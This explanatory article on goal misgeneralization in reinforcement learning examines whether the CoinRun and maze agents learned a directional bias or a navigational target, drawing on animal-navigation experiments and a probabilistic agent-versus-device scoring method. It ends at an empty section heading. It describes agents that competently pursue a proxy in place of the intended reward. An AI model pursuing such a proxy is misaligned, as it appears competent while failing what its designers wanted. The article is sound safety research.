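# Directional Action Biases and Navigational Targets in Reinforcement Learning Misgeneralization

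## The two experiments and the terms needed to compare them

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error from a numerical signal called the reward. Sometimes an agent remains skillful in a new situation but uses its skill to do something that was never rewarded in itself. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization, and two of its standard demonstrations come from simple video games. In CoinRun, an agent that was rewarded only for reaching a coin runs past the coin to the end of the level. In a maze game, an agent that was rewarded only for reaching a piece of cheese walks to the top-right corner without getting the cheese.

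Each behavior can plausibly be described as a habit of taking certain actions, such as moving right, or as heading for a place. Either way, the agent would make much the same movements in most levels.

Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) reported both experiments in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Koch and Langosco also presented the results on the forum LessWrong, in *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021), where jbkjr is Jack Koch's username.

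### Policies, rewards, actors and critics

At each step of a game, the agent receives an observation, here a color image of 64 by 64 pixels, and takes an action, such as a step to the left or a jump. The policy is the function that turns the observation into a probability for each available action. In these experiments the policy is a neural network, a long series of arithmetic operations with many adjustable numbers. Before training, these numbers are arbitrary and the agent acts aimlessly. During training, the agent plays for a very long time while the training algorithm slightly adjusts the numbers to make actions with better results than expected more probable.

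"Better" here means more reward. The reward function assigns a number to each step based on the situation before the action, the action itself and the situation after it. In both games that number is zero until the agent reaches the coin or the cheese. Reward affects the policy only through the adjustments made in training. It does not appear in the image, and after training the policy stays the same whether or not the agent collects anything.

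The critic supplies the expectation against which a result is judged. Koch and colleagues used an actor-critic method, in which one network has two outputs. The actor is the policy. The critic estimates the value of the current situation, meaning the reward still to come, with later reward counting for slightly less. In their settings, each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.999, so a coin 50 steps away counts for about 95% of a coin at hand, and a coin 500 steps away for about 61%. A good critic's estimate therefore rises as the agent nears the coin.

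The critic's estimates guide changes to the actor during training, but the actor alone chooses actions during play. As jbkjr and Langosco point out, the policy may therefore pick actions that lead to something worse by the critic's estimate. What the agent seems to have learned to pursue may depend on whether one examines the actor or the critic.

The network also has no memory. It receives one image at a time, so each action depends only on the current image.

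### What it means to test on new levels

An agent that plays one level thousands of times can memorize the right sequence of button presses. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) tested whether agents learn more than that. They built CoinRun, a game in which a program generates each level from a seed number, then trained agents on a fixed set of levels and tested them on new ones without further training. After training on 100 levels, agents with the better of two standard networks solved about 99% of those levels but only 67% of new ones. After training on 16,000 levels, they solved about 98% of both.

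Koch and colleagues trained their agents on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps, so the agents could handle new arrangements of platforms or corridors without much difficulty.

In that kind of test, the new levels come from the same generator as the training levels, so if the coin always lies at the far right in training, it also does in the test. A harder test changes the generator so that a pattern that held throughout training no longer does. Machine learning researchers call this testing out of distribution, and both experiments depend on it.

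### The two games

CoinRun is a side-view platform game. The character starts at the far left of the level, and the coin is at the far right, beside the end wall. Saws, chasms and patrolling enemies lie between them, and colliding with any obstacle kills the character immediately. A level ends when the character takes the coin or dies, or after 1,000 steps. The view is centered on the character, so the far end of the level appears only as the character approaches it.

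The maze is one of sixteen games in Procgen, which Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*. Procgen also includes a revised CoinRun. In the maze game, the player is a mouse, seen from above, that starts in the bottom-left corner and can move up, down, left or right. The maze contains one piece of cheese. The generator builds a new maze for every level, from 3 by 3 to 25 by 25 squares, with only one route between any two squares. The image shows the whole maze at every step, so the route to a square above and to the right of the mouse is visible, though it may begin by going down or left.

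Koch and colleagues changed the test in the CoinRun experiment and the training in the maze experiment. In CoinRun, they trained the agent on the ordinary game and tested it with the coin at a random spot that the character could still reach. In the maze, they trained the agent with the cheese always in the top-right corner and tested it on the ordinary game, which puts the cheese on a random square.

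The CoinRun agent generally ignored the coin, sometimes bumping into it by accident, and continued to the right end of the level. The maze agent ignored the cheese and went to the top-right corner.

### Goal misgeneralization and capability failure

Informally, goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent keeps its skills in new situations but acts as if it were pursuing something other than what it was rewarded for. The 2021 paper called this an "objective robustness failure." In a capability failure, the agent stops acting competently at all, as most people would expect of a program in an unfamiliar situation.

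*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) shows both failures in a single agent. The agent moves through a three-dimensional world full of obstacles and has to visit colored spheres in the right order, which it can learn by following a partner that knows the order. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent, which is a capability failure. When they left the view alone but supplied a partner that visits the spheres in a wrong order, the agent skillfully followed that partner and was penalized repeatedly. This competent pursuit of the wrong thing earned a heavily negative reward, whereas an agent that is stuck or moves at random usually earns 0 or 1.

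The same division applies to CoinRun. Koch and colleagues counted a capability failure when the agent died or got stuck and reached neither the coin nor the end of the level, and a failure of objective when it missed the coin but reached the end.

The reward in these games was specified correctly. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) states that the CoinRun agent receives reward if and only if it collects the coin. But in training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) explains that the agent cannot tell from its training data which of the two it should move toward. A proxy is something that accompanies reward in training but separates from it later. Koch and colleagues name three conditions that allow an agent to pursue a proxy instead of the reward: training varied enough to produce real skills, a proxy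 that tracks the reward during that training, and a new setting in which the two separate. These conditions do not guarantee the failure, because whether the agent follows the proxy depends on the built-in biases of the network and the training method.

In CoinRun, moving right, reaching the end of the level, and standing next to a wall were all proxies that correlated with reward during training. Seeing the agent miss the coin rules out the coin as its target but leaves each of these proxies possible.

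The words "as if" in the definition also leave open which of them is the agent's goal. Koch and colleagues borrow the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", under which a system has a goal whenever describing it as having one helps predict its behavior. They do not assume that the network contains a representation of the goal, and Shah and colleagues do not require an inner representation or a desire either. By this standard, "it goes right" and "it goes to the end" both count as goals, because both predict most of what the CoinRun agent does. The 2022 revision of Koch and colleagues' paper added a formal definition based on probabilities, but most later writers have used the informal one to describe the two games.

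### From one label to two

In 2021 the researchers grouped their experiments by type of failure and put CoinRun and the cheese maze together under "action space proxies". They wrote that an agent in this group replaces the reward with a simple rule about actions, such as "move right". They conjectured that training had favored this rule because it was simple to carry out, and they extended the conjecture to the maze.

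Elsewhere in the same post, jbkjr and Langosco say that the CoinRun agent learned to "reach the far right end of the level" and that the maze agent learned to navigate to the upper right corner. A few paragraphs later, they call the feature that the agents learned instead of the coin and the cheese "positional." A position is a destination, which a rule about actions doesn't need, but they switch between the two without comment.

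The first readers also disagreed about how to describe what the CoinRun agent had learned. In comments under the post, Rohin Shah summarized the work and wrote that the agent learns to move to the right. Jacob Hilton, one of the creators of Procgen, wrote that the agent was beyond doubt best described as trying to get to the end of the level.

Adam Shimi, also commenting there, objected to the grouping itself. Shimi wrote that going to the top-right corner "feels significantly more complex than always move right". The rules of the games support this. A CoinRun character will get far by moving right and jumping when necessary, but in many mazes a mouse that moves only up and right will soon reach a wall where the only open route leads in another direction.

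Shimi also suggested that the difference might matter for training because of the gap in complexity between the proxy and the intended goal. A smaller gap might take fewer well-chosen examples to correct. Shimi noticed that CoinRun did not seem to fit this idea. Its gap might be large, yet placing the coin at random just 2% of the time in training had cut the failures of objective to about a third.

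The remark about complexity was an unmeasured impression, and it does not establish that the maze agent is heading for a corner. A mouse that is generally good at following corridors and biased toward moving up and right might also reach the corner in many mazes. But the remark does remove the reason for grouping the two games, because if no simple rule about actions gets a mouse through the mazes, then "simple in terms of actions" cannot explain both results.

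The paper appeared in revised form in 2022 as *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Koch and colleagues now split the single group into "directional" and "location" proxies. They classified the maze as location and CoinRun as both, because CoinRun's actor and critic differed. The actor kept moving right even through an end wall that the researchers had made passable, while the critic gave its highest values to the spot just in front of that wall. The location label for CoinRun is therefore based on the critic, which does not choose the actions.

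Later accounts mostly leave out this distinction. Shah and colleagues, who repeated the CoinRun experiment, and *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* both describe the learned goal as reaching the end of the level. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* names the rightmost point of the level as the candidate goal, but reports that the agent "just moves to the right".

Two publications from 2026 still describe the CoinRun agent's behavior in different terms. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the agent ignored the moved coin and navigated to the coin's original location. Describing the target as a place fits CoinRun poorly, because levels differ in the number and length of their sections, so the coin never had one fixed location. At most it had a typical one, at the end beside the wall. Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*,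 instead write that CoinRun agents learned "directional preferences", and they reserve "positional proxies" for the maze. This matches the 2022 labels for the actor, but their next sentence about CoinRun describes the agents as heading for "level endpoints".

An agent that moves right and an agent that heads for the end of the level will behave differently when a level continues beyond its usual end or the route to that end doubles back. For these two games and similar cases since, the question is whether the agent has a directional bias or a navigational target. A directional bias is a tendency to take certain actions regardless of where any destination is. A navigational target is a place the agent tends to reach from varied starting points by changing its actions to suit the layout.

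## What a directional bias and a navigational target each predict

Descriptions other than a directional bias or a navigational target could also fit these agents. An agent can get around obstacles, or keep arriving at the same spot, without having a destination, so an experimenter has to rule out other descriptions too.

### Five readings of the same behavior

The simplest reading is a pure directional bias, in which the agent takes each action with a fixed probability, for example right nine times in ten, whatever the image shows. No successful agent in either game can behave exactly like this, since a CoinRun character that ignored the saws would soon die. The reading is still useful because its predictions can be calculated exactly.

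A bias with local obstacle avoidance is more realistic. The agent reacts to obstacles within a few squares, jumping a gap or stepping round a block, and otherwise moves in its preferred direction. Where the level ends has no effect on its actions.

A wall-follower always keeps a wall on the same side and turns whenever the wall turns. People use this method to get out of mazes, and it doesn't require knowing where the exit is.

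A cue-follower acts on a visual feature that accompanied reward in training. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022), the revised version of the 2021 paper, mentions that the CoinRun agent might be navigating toward a tall, left-facing wall. If the wall were moved, a cue-follower would go to its new location.

An agent with a navigational target takes whatever actions the layout requires to reach the same place. Its network might compute a route, or it might have learned many separate responses that together lead there.

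Cues and places are not sharply distinct for these agents. The network receives only an image, so it has to recognize any location from visible features. The corner of a maze, for example, is where two outer walls meet. The difference appears when one feature moves and the others stay. An agent that follows a cue goes with the feature it depends on, while an agent that locates a place by several features together should still go to the old place.

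The same agent's behavior may also fit a directional bias in one part of a level and a navigational target in another. The end of a CoinRun level is out of view at first, so even an agent heading for it can do little except move right for most of the way.

### The predictions side by side

Five tests distinguish a directional bias from a navigational target. In a detour test, the agent must first move away from the supposed target to reach it. In an overshoot test, the agent can go past the supposed target. In a displacement test, it starts somewhere unusual. In a trade-off test, it can reach either of two supposed targets but not both. In the fifth test, the experimenter moves a landmark that always stood at the supposed target.

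| Reading | Detour | Overshoot | Displacement | Trade-off | Landmark moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure directional bias | Presses against the obstacle and gets round only by luck | Keeps going | Keeps its direction and ends up elsewhere | Gets whichever lies in its preferred direction | No change |
| Bias with local obstacle avoidance | Passes short detours, fails long ones | Keeps going | Keeps its direction apart from small deviations | Gets whichever lies in its preferred direction | No change, unless the landmark is an obstacle |
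| Wall-following | Gets round, but enters dead ends on the way | Follows the wall past the place | Arrives only if the same wall leads there | Gets whichever comes first along the wall | No change, unless the landmark is part of the wall |
| Cue-following | Heads for the cue and may get stuck behind an obstacle | Stays near the cue | Goes to the cue if it is visible | Goes to whichever has the cue | Goes with the landmark |
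| Navigational target | Moves away first, then arrives with few dead ends | Stops or comes back | Changes its actions and reaches the same place | Gives up one for the other, whatever the direction | Goes to the old place if other features identify it |

No single column distinguishes all five readings. An agent might also combine two of them, for instance by following a cue and being good at finding routes to it.

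### Detours

The detour test predates machine learning. In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), William James compared iron filings near a magnet with Romeo on his way to Juliet. Both take a straight line if nothing is in the way. If a card covers the magnet, the filings press against the card forever, but if a wall blocks Romeo, he climbs it or finds another way round. The filings' path is fixed and whether they reach the magnet depends on accident, whereas for Romeo "it is the end which is fixed" and the path can vary without limit.

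James's other example is closer to a maze. Air bubbles rising through water get trapped under an upside-down jar, though a short descent to the rim would free them. A frog in the same position also swims straight up at first, but then it explores and reaches the air by swimming back down, away from it, and out under the rim.

James took the choice of means to a fixed end as the mark of a mind. But he also reports that the physiologist Goltz removed the cerebral hemispheres of frogs and found that they would often still get out from under a glass placed over them. A detour around an obstacle therefore supports a smaller conclusion here, because it shows little about how elaborate the mechanism behind it is.

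A simple case shows how strongly a detour counts against a directional bias. Suppose the agent stands at the closed right-hand end of a corridor, and the only way onward is an opening some squares to the left. At every step it moves right with probability p = 0.9 and left with probability q = 0.1. At the closed end, a step to the right leaves it in place.

Let hᵢ be the average number of steps the agent needs to get from i squares left of the end to i + 1 squares left of it. At the end itself, each step has one chance in ten of going left, so

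h₀ = 1/q = 10.

Farther out, the agent can also lose ground. It uses one step, and with probability p that step takes it back to the right. It then needs hᵢ₋₁ steps on average to regain the lost square and another hᵢ to make the move it failed to make. This gives hᵢ = 1 + p(hᵢ₋₁ + hᵢ), which rearranges to

hᵢ = 1/q + (p/q)hᵢ₋₁.

The values from h₀ to h₄ are 10, 100, 910, 8,200 and 73,810. Adding them up gives the average time to get a given distance from the end. The table also shows the result with the probabilities swapped, so that the agent moves left nine times in ten.

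| Squares left of the end | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average steps, left with probability 0.1 | 10 | 110 | 1,020 | 9,220 | 83,030 |
| Average steps, left with probability 0.9 | 1.1 | 2.3 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 6.1 |

Each extra square multiplies the time by about nine, the ratio of p to q, for the agent biased to the right, but adds about one and a quarter steps for the other agent. With a limit of 1,000 steps, as in CoinRun, the agent biased to the right would move back five squares in about 1% of attempts.

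A single observation can therefore be strong evidence. Suppose the agent walks five squares to the left in a row. The policy that favors left does this with probability 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, and the policy that favors right does it with probability 0.1⁵, or 0.00001. The walk is therefore 9⁵ = 59,049 times as likely under the first policy. The formal definition of goal misgeneralization in Langosco and colleagues' paper also compares how probable the agent's path is under goal-directed policies, called "agents", and under other policies, called "devices".

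The figure of 59,049 to 1 compares two particular policies, neither of which has a target. A bias toward the left would explain the retreat just as well. Seeing the same agent turn left or right depending on where the route leads rules out a fixed bias in either direction.

The result also depends on how strong the bias is. An agent that moves right with probability 0.6 and left with probability 0.4 takes about 74 steps on average to retreat five squares, which would hardly look remarkable. But in an open corridor that agent gains only one square every five steps, while the agent with p = 0.9 gains four. Fixed probabilities can't produce both fast progress to the right and quick retreats to the left, so an experimenter should measure speed in an open corridor as well as success at detours.

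### Short detours and long ones

An agent that "moves right while avoiding obstacles" does not choose actions with fixed probabilities, so the corridor calculation does not apply to it directly. It will pass many detour tests. For example, an agent that reacts to anything within three squares will step round a block two squares high, because the edge of the block is within range.

A dead end ten squares deep, however, can trap the agent until time runs out. The agent turns back at the closed end, but after about four steps to the left, the closed end is out of range. Nothing nearby then blocks the way to the right, so the agent follows its bias back to the closed end, and the cycle can repeat. To get out, it would have to take the remaining steps against its bias, and the average time for those steps again grows by a constant factor with every square.

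An agent with memory could break this cycle by remembering the closed end and continuing left, but the networks in these two games have no memory. If such a network responds only to its immediate surroundings, and those look the same on the way out as on the way in, its action probabilities will also be the same.

A report that an agent "got round an obstacle" is therefore hard to interpret unless it gives the length of the detour. Nobody knows in advance how far a trained network's skill at local avoidance extends. In the maze game, the image shows the whole layout, so any limit would come from how much of that information the network uses. Varying the length of the detour can help distinguish the two explanations. Under a bias with local avoidance, success should drop sharply once the detour exceeds some range. An agent with a target may also make more mistakes on longer routes, but its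 success should fall more slowly.

### Why getting round is not enough

A wall-follower can get out of a dead end of any depth, because the wall it follows leads back out. In a maze with only one route between any two squares, like those in the maze game, it will eventually pass through every square, including any that an observer might propose as its target. A long detour therefore rules out a directional bias but doesn't show that the agent has a target.

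The wall-follower gives itself away by its route. It enters every side branch on the side it follows, and each square in those branches costs it two extra steps, one going in and one coming out. If the direct route takes d steps and the branches it enters contain b squares, it needs

d + 2b

steps. With a direct route of 20 steps and 30 squares of side branches, that comes to 80 steps. An agent with a target and some skill at finding routes should need not many more than 20.

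In a single maze, the branches may all lie on the side that the wall-follower ignores, making its route look direct. Testing many mazes avoids this problem, as does testing each maze along with its mirror image, because an agent that always keeps the wall on its right will enter the branches in one version that it passes in the other.

A network without memory is unlikely to follow walls. To keep the wall on its right, an agent has to know which way it is facing, and a network without memory can only get this from the image. Searching by trial and error is also hard for it. On the way out of a dead end, it passes through the same squares as on the way in, and unless the image differs, it is as likely to turn back into the dead end as it was to enter. If such an agent regularly crosses large mazes, it must be choosing the correct branch most of the time. This doesn't show whether it chooses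 branches to reach a place or to reach something visible there.

### Moving the landmark

Psychologists studying rats ran into this problem in the 1940s. Many believed that a rat in a maze learns responses to stimuli, such as turning right at a certain junction, while Edward Tolman believed that it learns where the food is. In a 1946 paper, Tolman and two colleagues admitted that their theory, as they had usually stated it, was indistinguishable from the rival one.

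Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish (1946), in *Studies in Spatial Learning. I. Orientation and the Short-Cut*, attributed the problem to a definition. Their earlier writings had implied that a hungry rat "expects food" at a location if it runs down the path it was trained to take there. A habit of running down the path would be enough to satisfy this definition. Under their new definition, the experimenter blocks the practiced path and offers others, and the rat expects food at the location if it takes the path that points straight there. The definition of a navigational target follows the same principle.

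They then tested whether any rats met the new definition. During training, the rats crossed a round table, ran through an alley, turned left and then right twice, and reached the food. After each rat had made five complete runs, the researchers blocked the alley and attached a fan of new paths to the table. Of the 53 rats that made a choice, 19, or 36%, took the path that ended four inches from the former entrance to the food box. An even spread over the twelve long paths would have put four or five rats on each. Only 9% took either of the two paths closest to the practiced one.

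Most of the rats went elsewhere, so the result shows a tendency in only some of them. A more serious weakness is that the only lamp in the room stood six inches behind the food and stayed there during the test, so the rats might have run toward the light. Tolman and colleagues replied that the light reached the chosen path at an angle of 50 degrees, whereas in training the rats had faced it head-on. If the rats had treated these angles as similar, they should also have chosen the neighboring paths, where the angles were 40 and 60 degrees, but only five rats did.

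This reply does not settle the matter, because a rat steering for the lamp would also prefer the path that led closest to it over the paths on either side. Moving the lamp while leaving everything else in place would have been a better check. The researchers conceded that rats need landmarks to judge where they are, and argued that the lamp had served as one.

Two years later Blodgett and McCutchan did move a landmark, according to Goodman's (2021) review, *Place vs. Response Learning*. They trained rats to run from one arm of a cross-shaped maze to food in another, in plain surroundings with a single reflective disc outside the maze. When they moved the disc to the opposite side of the room, most rats still made the same turn. Following the disc would not have shown that the rats had learned a place, however, because running toward a single cue can itself be a learned response to a stimulus,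 as Goodman points out. Later versions used rooms with many objects and left them in place.

The same applies to a game level. If the experimenter moves the only feature that marks a location, the location has in effect moved too, so a cue-follower and an agent with a target will both go to the new spot. To tell them apart, the experimenter has to leave at least one other feature marking the old location.

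### Changing the starting point

In a companion experiment, *Studies in Spatial Learning. II. Place Learning versus Response Learning* (1946), Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish changed the starting point instead of the route. Rats in a cross-shaped maze started sometimes from one arm and sometimes from the opposite arm. For some rats the food was always in the same place, so they had to turn left from one start and right from the other. For other rats the food moved so that the same turn always led to it. The rats that had to go to the same place learned much faster than the rats that had to make the same turn.

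Other laboratories often found the opposite. According to Goodman, rats in the standard food-rewarded version tend to go to the place after a little training and to repeat the turn after a lot of it. Rats are also more likely to go to the place when the surroundings are varied than when they are plain. Frank Restle reviewed the dispute in 1957 and concluded that rats are not by nature either place learners or turn learners. Likewise, a finding about one trained agent may not hold for the same kind of agent after longer or different training.

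The rat experiments apply only partly to games because a rat's turn is relative to its body, while "right" in CoinRun is a fixed direction on the screen, like a compass heading. Suppose a rat trained from the north arm has found food in the west arm. If it starts from the south and repeats its turn, it goes east. If it heads for the food, it goes west, but it would also go west if it had merely learned to go west. Starting the rat from the opposite arm can therefore distinguish a learned turn from a learned place, but not a learned compass heading from a learned place. To distinguish those, the experimenter has to move the start so that the food lies in a new compass direction.

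In the experiments behind Perdeck (1958), *Two Types of Orientation in Migrating Starlings*, Albert Perdeck's teams caught starlings on the Dutch coast in autumn, on their way to winter quarters in northwestern Europe, and flew them to Switzerland for release. A later series took birds to Spain, and the two series together involved more than 14,000 starlings. According to the review *Do first-time avian migrants know where they are going*, such experiments test whether a bird has only a compass, which gives it a direction, or also some kind of map, which it needs to correct for having been moved.

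Young birds on their first migration kept their heading and ended up in southern France and northern Spain. Adults, which had presumably made the journey before, corrected toward the usual wintering grounds. *Revisiting Perdeck's massive avian migration experiments debunks alternative social interpretations* (Pot, Visser and colleagues, 2024) reports average directions calculated from the original records, measured clockwise from north. Young birds released in the Netherlands flew at 220 degrees, roughly southwest, and those released in Switzerland at 237 degrees. Adults released in Switzerland and found in winter had flown at 293 degrees, between west and northwest.

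The adults did not correct their course at once. Those found in October and November had flown on average at 211 degrees, close to the old heading. A displacement test can miss a target if it ends too early, since an observer who had stopped counting at the end of November would have classed the adults with the young birds. There were only 12 adults in each of these two groups, but the ranges of uncertainty around the two directions do not overlap.

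The young starlings might also have reached their destinations by joining local flocks. Perdeck raised this possibility but lacked the data to check it. Pot and colleagues compared the displaced young birds with starlings ringed in Switzerland, which flew in a more southerly direction, at about 215 degrees, and regularly crossed to North Africa. None of the displaced young birds crossed to North Africa, and traveling with adults made no detectable difference to their direction. Whether the heading was entirely inherited or partly learned remains open, but the comparison with a directional bias requires only that the young birds kept to it after their starting point had changed.

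Displacement is harder to arrange in the two games than it was with starlings. No square in a maze lies above or to the right of the top-right corner, so a bias toward up and right favors the direction of the corner from every possible start. The same is true of a rightward bias and the right-hand end of a CoinRun level. A new starting point helps tell a bias from a target mainly when it changes the route, such as when the agent must first go down or left.

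### Going past the target

Staying at a place is evidence that an agent targets it only if the agent could have gone farther. James's filings stay at the card because it blocks them, and an agent with a bias toward up and right will stay in the top-right corner because the walls block it. In CoinRun, the agent could pass through the end wall, and Langosco and colleagues predicted that an agent targeting the wall would stay there or return after going through.

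An agent that fails this test could still have had some kind of target. Training levels ended at the coin, so the agent never had to choose an action after reaching it, and training never adjusted the policy for that situation. Although coming back would be strong evidence for a target, carrying on is weaker evidence against one.

Stopping can also have causes other than arrival at a particular place. *An Experiment on the Ending of Autumn Migration in Starlings* (Perdeck, 1964) examined what makes a young bird end its first migration, since it keeps a heading and cannot be flying to a place it knows. The birds released at Barcelona had good wintering country within about 150 kilometers. Those caught late in the season, near the end of their migration, stopped early. All 13 found in the first winter were within 300 kilometers of the release point. Of comparable birds released in Switzerland,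 which is poor wintering country, only 6% stayed that close. Birds caught earlier in the autumn mostly flew on past the good country near Barcelona, many of them to the far southwest of Spain.

The young starlings thus combined a heading with a stopping condition that depended on how far along they were in their migration and on their surroundings. An agent in a game could do the same by moving right until a certain kind of scenery appeared. It would pass an overshoot test at the usual end of the level, and only a displacement test or a moved landmark would show that it was not targeting a particular place.

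### Giving up one thing for another

The trade-off test is based on the argument that an agent will never make a detour for something it has not come to value. If an agent goes out of its way for one object and loses time or the chance to get another, the first object must have some weight in its choices. The experimenter can then move the rejected object closer and see whether the agent switches to it. If it does, both objects matter to the agent, and the distance at which it switches gives a rough measure of how much.

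The argument does not work in reverse. An agent might ignore an object because it values something else more, does not recognize the object in an unfamiliar position, or cannot find the way there.

A directional bias can also look like a preference for the corner. If the cheese is down a branch to the left and the route to the corner continues to the right, an agent biased toward the right will pass up the cheese every time. The test therefore needs some mazes in which the corner route starts to the right or upward, and others in which it starts to the left or downward while the cheese route leads the other way. Researchers who study the maze agents look in particular at the decision square, where the two routes split. In the second kind of maze, an agent biased toward up and right should take the cheese branch, while an agent with a corner target should leave the cheese behind.

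## Scoring goal-directedness with probabilities

A retreat of five squares was 59,049 times as likely under one corridor policy as under another, but an experimenter rarely knows in advance which two policies to compare. The target could be any of several hundred squares, and many simple rules could have produced the same path. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) averages the path's probability over all the candidate targets and, separately, over all the candidate rules, then compares the two averages.

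### Agents and devices

In this method, an "agent" is a policy that pursues some reward, which is a narrower meaning than usual in reinforcement learning. A "device" is a policy that follows a rule from input to output.

The calculation starts from a recorded path, which lists what the policy observed and did at each step. In the test world, a triangle moves up, down, left or right on a grid with walls and four colored balloons.

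A device's rule assigns an action to each combination of the last action and the kind of cell directly ahead. With six kinds of cell and four last actions there are 24 combinations, and so 4²⁴ possible rules. Each rule may also slip and produce a different action. The device mixture is the probability of the recorded actions, averaged over rules and slip rates. If a combination came up n times and the policy always responded with the same action, those n actions contribute a factor of

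6 / ((n + 1)(n + 2)(n + 3)).

Each balloon is a possible goal for the agents. The researchers work out the best actions toward each goal from every square. A model agent takes a best action with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε. If each step in a path of T steps was the only best action, the path's probability averaged over all values of ε from 0 to 1 is 1/(T + 1). The agent mixture is the average of the path's ε-averaged probabilities over all the goals.

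If agent and device start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the policy is an agent as the agent mixture divided by the sum of both mixtures.

Orseau and colleagues report each mixture's score as a negative natural logarithm, so a lower number means a better prediction, and each point of difference changes the odds by a factor of about 2.7. A triangle running in circles for 25 steps scored 18.0 as a device and 37.5 as an agent. One that turned whenever it met a wall scored 20.1 as a device and 45.6 as an agent, so the method correctly identified a kind of wall-follower as a device. A triangle that went straight to a balloon scored 18.2 as a device and 11.3 as an agent. Even a triangle that took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away scored better as an agent, at 72.0 against 83.5 as a device.

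None of this requires the policy to plan. The researchers give the example of AlphaGo's policy network, which plays Go well without searching ahead. Its moves are easier to predict by assuming it wants to win than by looking at a list of its weights. The networks in CoinRun and the maze game, which react to one image at a time, could also count as agents.

### The formal definition of goal misgeneralization

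Langosco and colleagues built their formal definition on this method. They write the two mixtures as

p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p_agt(τ | R) · η_agt(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p_dev(τ | d) · η_dev(d).

Here τ is a trajectory, the path that the policy took, R is a reward function, and d is a device. p_agt(τ | R) is the probability that an agent pursuing R would produce τ, and p_dev(τ | d) is the probability that device d would. The priors η_agt(R) and η_dev(d) are the weights on R and d before anyone sees the path. Σ is the sum over all the reward functions or all the devices.

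Under their Definition 2.1, a policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if, in the changed test environment, it earns little of the intended reward and p_agt(τ) is greater than p_dev(τ) on average over its trajectories. A policy that earns little reward but looks more like a device than an agent does not qualify.

The same quantities indicate which goal the policy seems to pursue. Given the path τ, the probability of a reward function R is proportional to p_agt(τ | R) · η_agt(R).

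The definition doesn't specify which reward functions to consider. Since a reward may depend on the action taken, a valid reward function could give one point for every "right" action, and a policy that always moves right would maximize it. Whether a policy with this directional bias counts as an agent or a device therefore depends on whether the researcher included that reward function in the set.

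### The gridworld check

To check the definition, Laurent Orseau calculated both mixtures on a 20-by-20 grid. Each possible goal was a single square, and all squares were equally likely beforehand. The devices saw only the type of square they faced: empty, wall, start or goal. The researchers scored four types of path.

| Type of path | How the researchers made it | −log p_agt | −log p_dev | Probability of agent |
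|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | Shortest route from a random start to the usual goal square | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal misgeneralization | Shortest route to the usual square, although the intended goal is now elsewhere | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Capability failure | Random moves for 50 steps, unless the path meets the memorized route and follows it to the usual square | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
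| Robust | Shortest route to the intended goal, wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

For the misgeneralizing path, the difference of 15.9 points equals odds of about 8 million to one in favor of an agent. The odds for the capability failure favored a device, but only by about 14 to 1. Fifty random choices among four actions have a score of 50 × ln 4, or about 69, so the device mixture predicted that path no better than guessing, and the "device" label means only that the agent mixture did slightly worse.

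The check shows that the formula gives the right answer when the researchers already know it. They generated the paths by rule, including the misgeneralizing path, which they made head for a fixed square. They did not score the trained CoinRun or maze agents, or a policy that always moves right, which is the policy most relevant to CoinRun. Telling a shortest route from a random walk is also easier than telling a target from a directional bias.

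### How a policy that always moves right would score

The formulas for the balloon world are simple enough that we can work out the missing case by hand. Suppose a maze has a dead-end corridor 20 squares long and one square wide. The policy starts at the left end, facing right, and takes 19 steps to the right.

All 19 steps follow the same combination, an empty cell ahead and "right" as the last action. The device mixture therefore gives the path a probability of 6/(20 × 21 × 22), or 1 in 1,540. Among single-square goals, only the far end fits the whole path, and it gives the path a probability of 1/20. With N candidate squares, the agent mixture gives the path a probability of about 1/(20N), because the other squares add less than 3%.

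With only the corridor's 20 squares as candidates, that probability is 1 in 400, and the policy looks more like an agent than a device by nearly 4 to 1. With 200 candidates from the whole maze, the probability is 1 in 4,000, and the same 19 steps look more like a device by 2.6 to 1. The classification changes at 77 candidates, even though the policy's behavior is the same.

Now suppose that the corridor ends after ten steps and the only way onward is back to the left. The policy walks to the closed end and presses against it 20 times. Two combinations come up, one with an empty cell ahead and one with a wall, so the device mixture gives the path a probability of 1/286 × 1/1,771, or about 1 in 510,000. The best-fitting goal is the closed end, but an agent with that goal could press up or down just as well, so each press to the right has a one-in-three chance. With 200 candidates, the agent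 mixture gives the path a probability of about 1 in 22 trillion. The path is therefore about 43 million times as probable under the device mixture as under the agent mixture.

A policy with a target beyond the dead end would score very differently. Suppose it starts facing the closed end, walks five squares left, goes up two squares through an opening and then walks ten squares right, and this is the only shortest route to its target. The agent mixture assigns this path a probability of 1 in 3,600. The device mixture assigns it 1 in 3.9 million, partly because no rule based on the next cell can explain why the policy went straight for several squares and then turned. The path favors an agent by about 1,100 to one.

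A directional bias with local obstacle avoidance is harder to score. The devices respond only to the next cell, so they would poorly predict a policy that reacts to obstacles three squares away. That policy could be scored as an agent just because some square near the end of its path fits better as a goal. The calculation assumes that every path comes from one mixture or the other, so a high probability of "agent" may reflect a poor set of devices. A fair test of the CoinRun agent would need devices that respond to a wider area.

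Adding more devices also has a limit. If the set includes every possible computer program, some of the devices will compute routes. Orseau and colleagues point out that the description of an agent as a device is then longer by at most a fixed amount, however long the path.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

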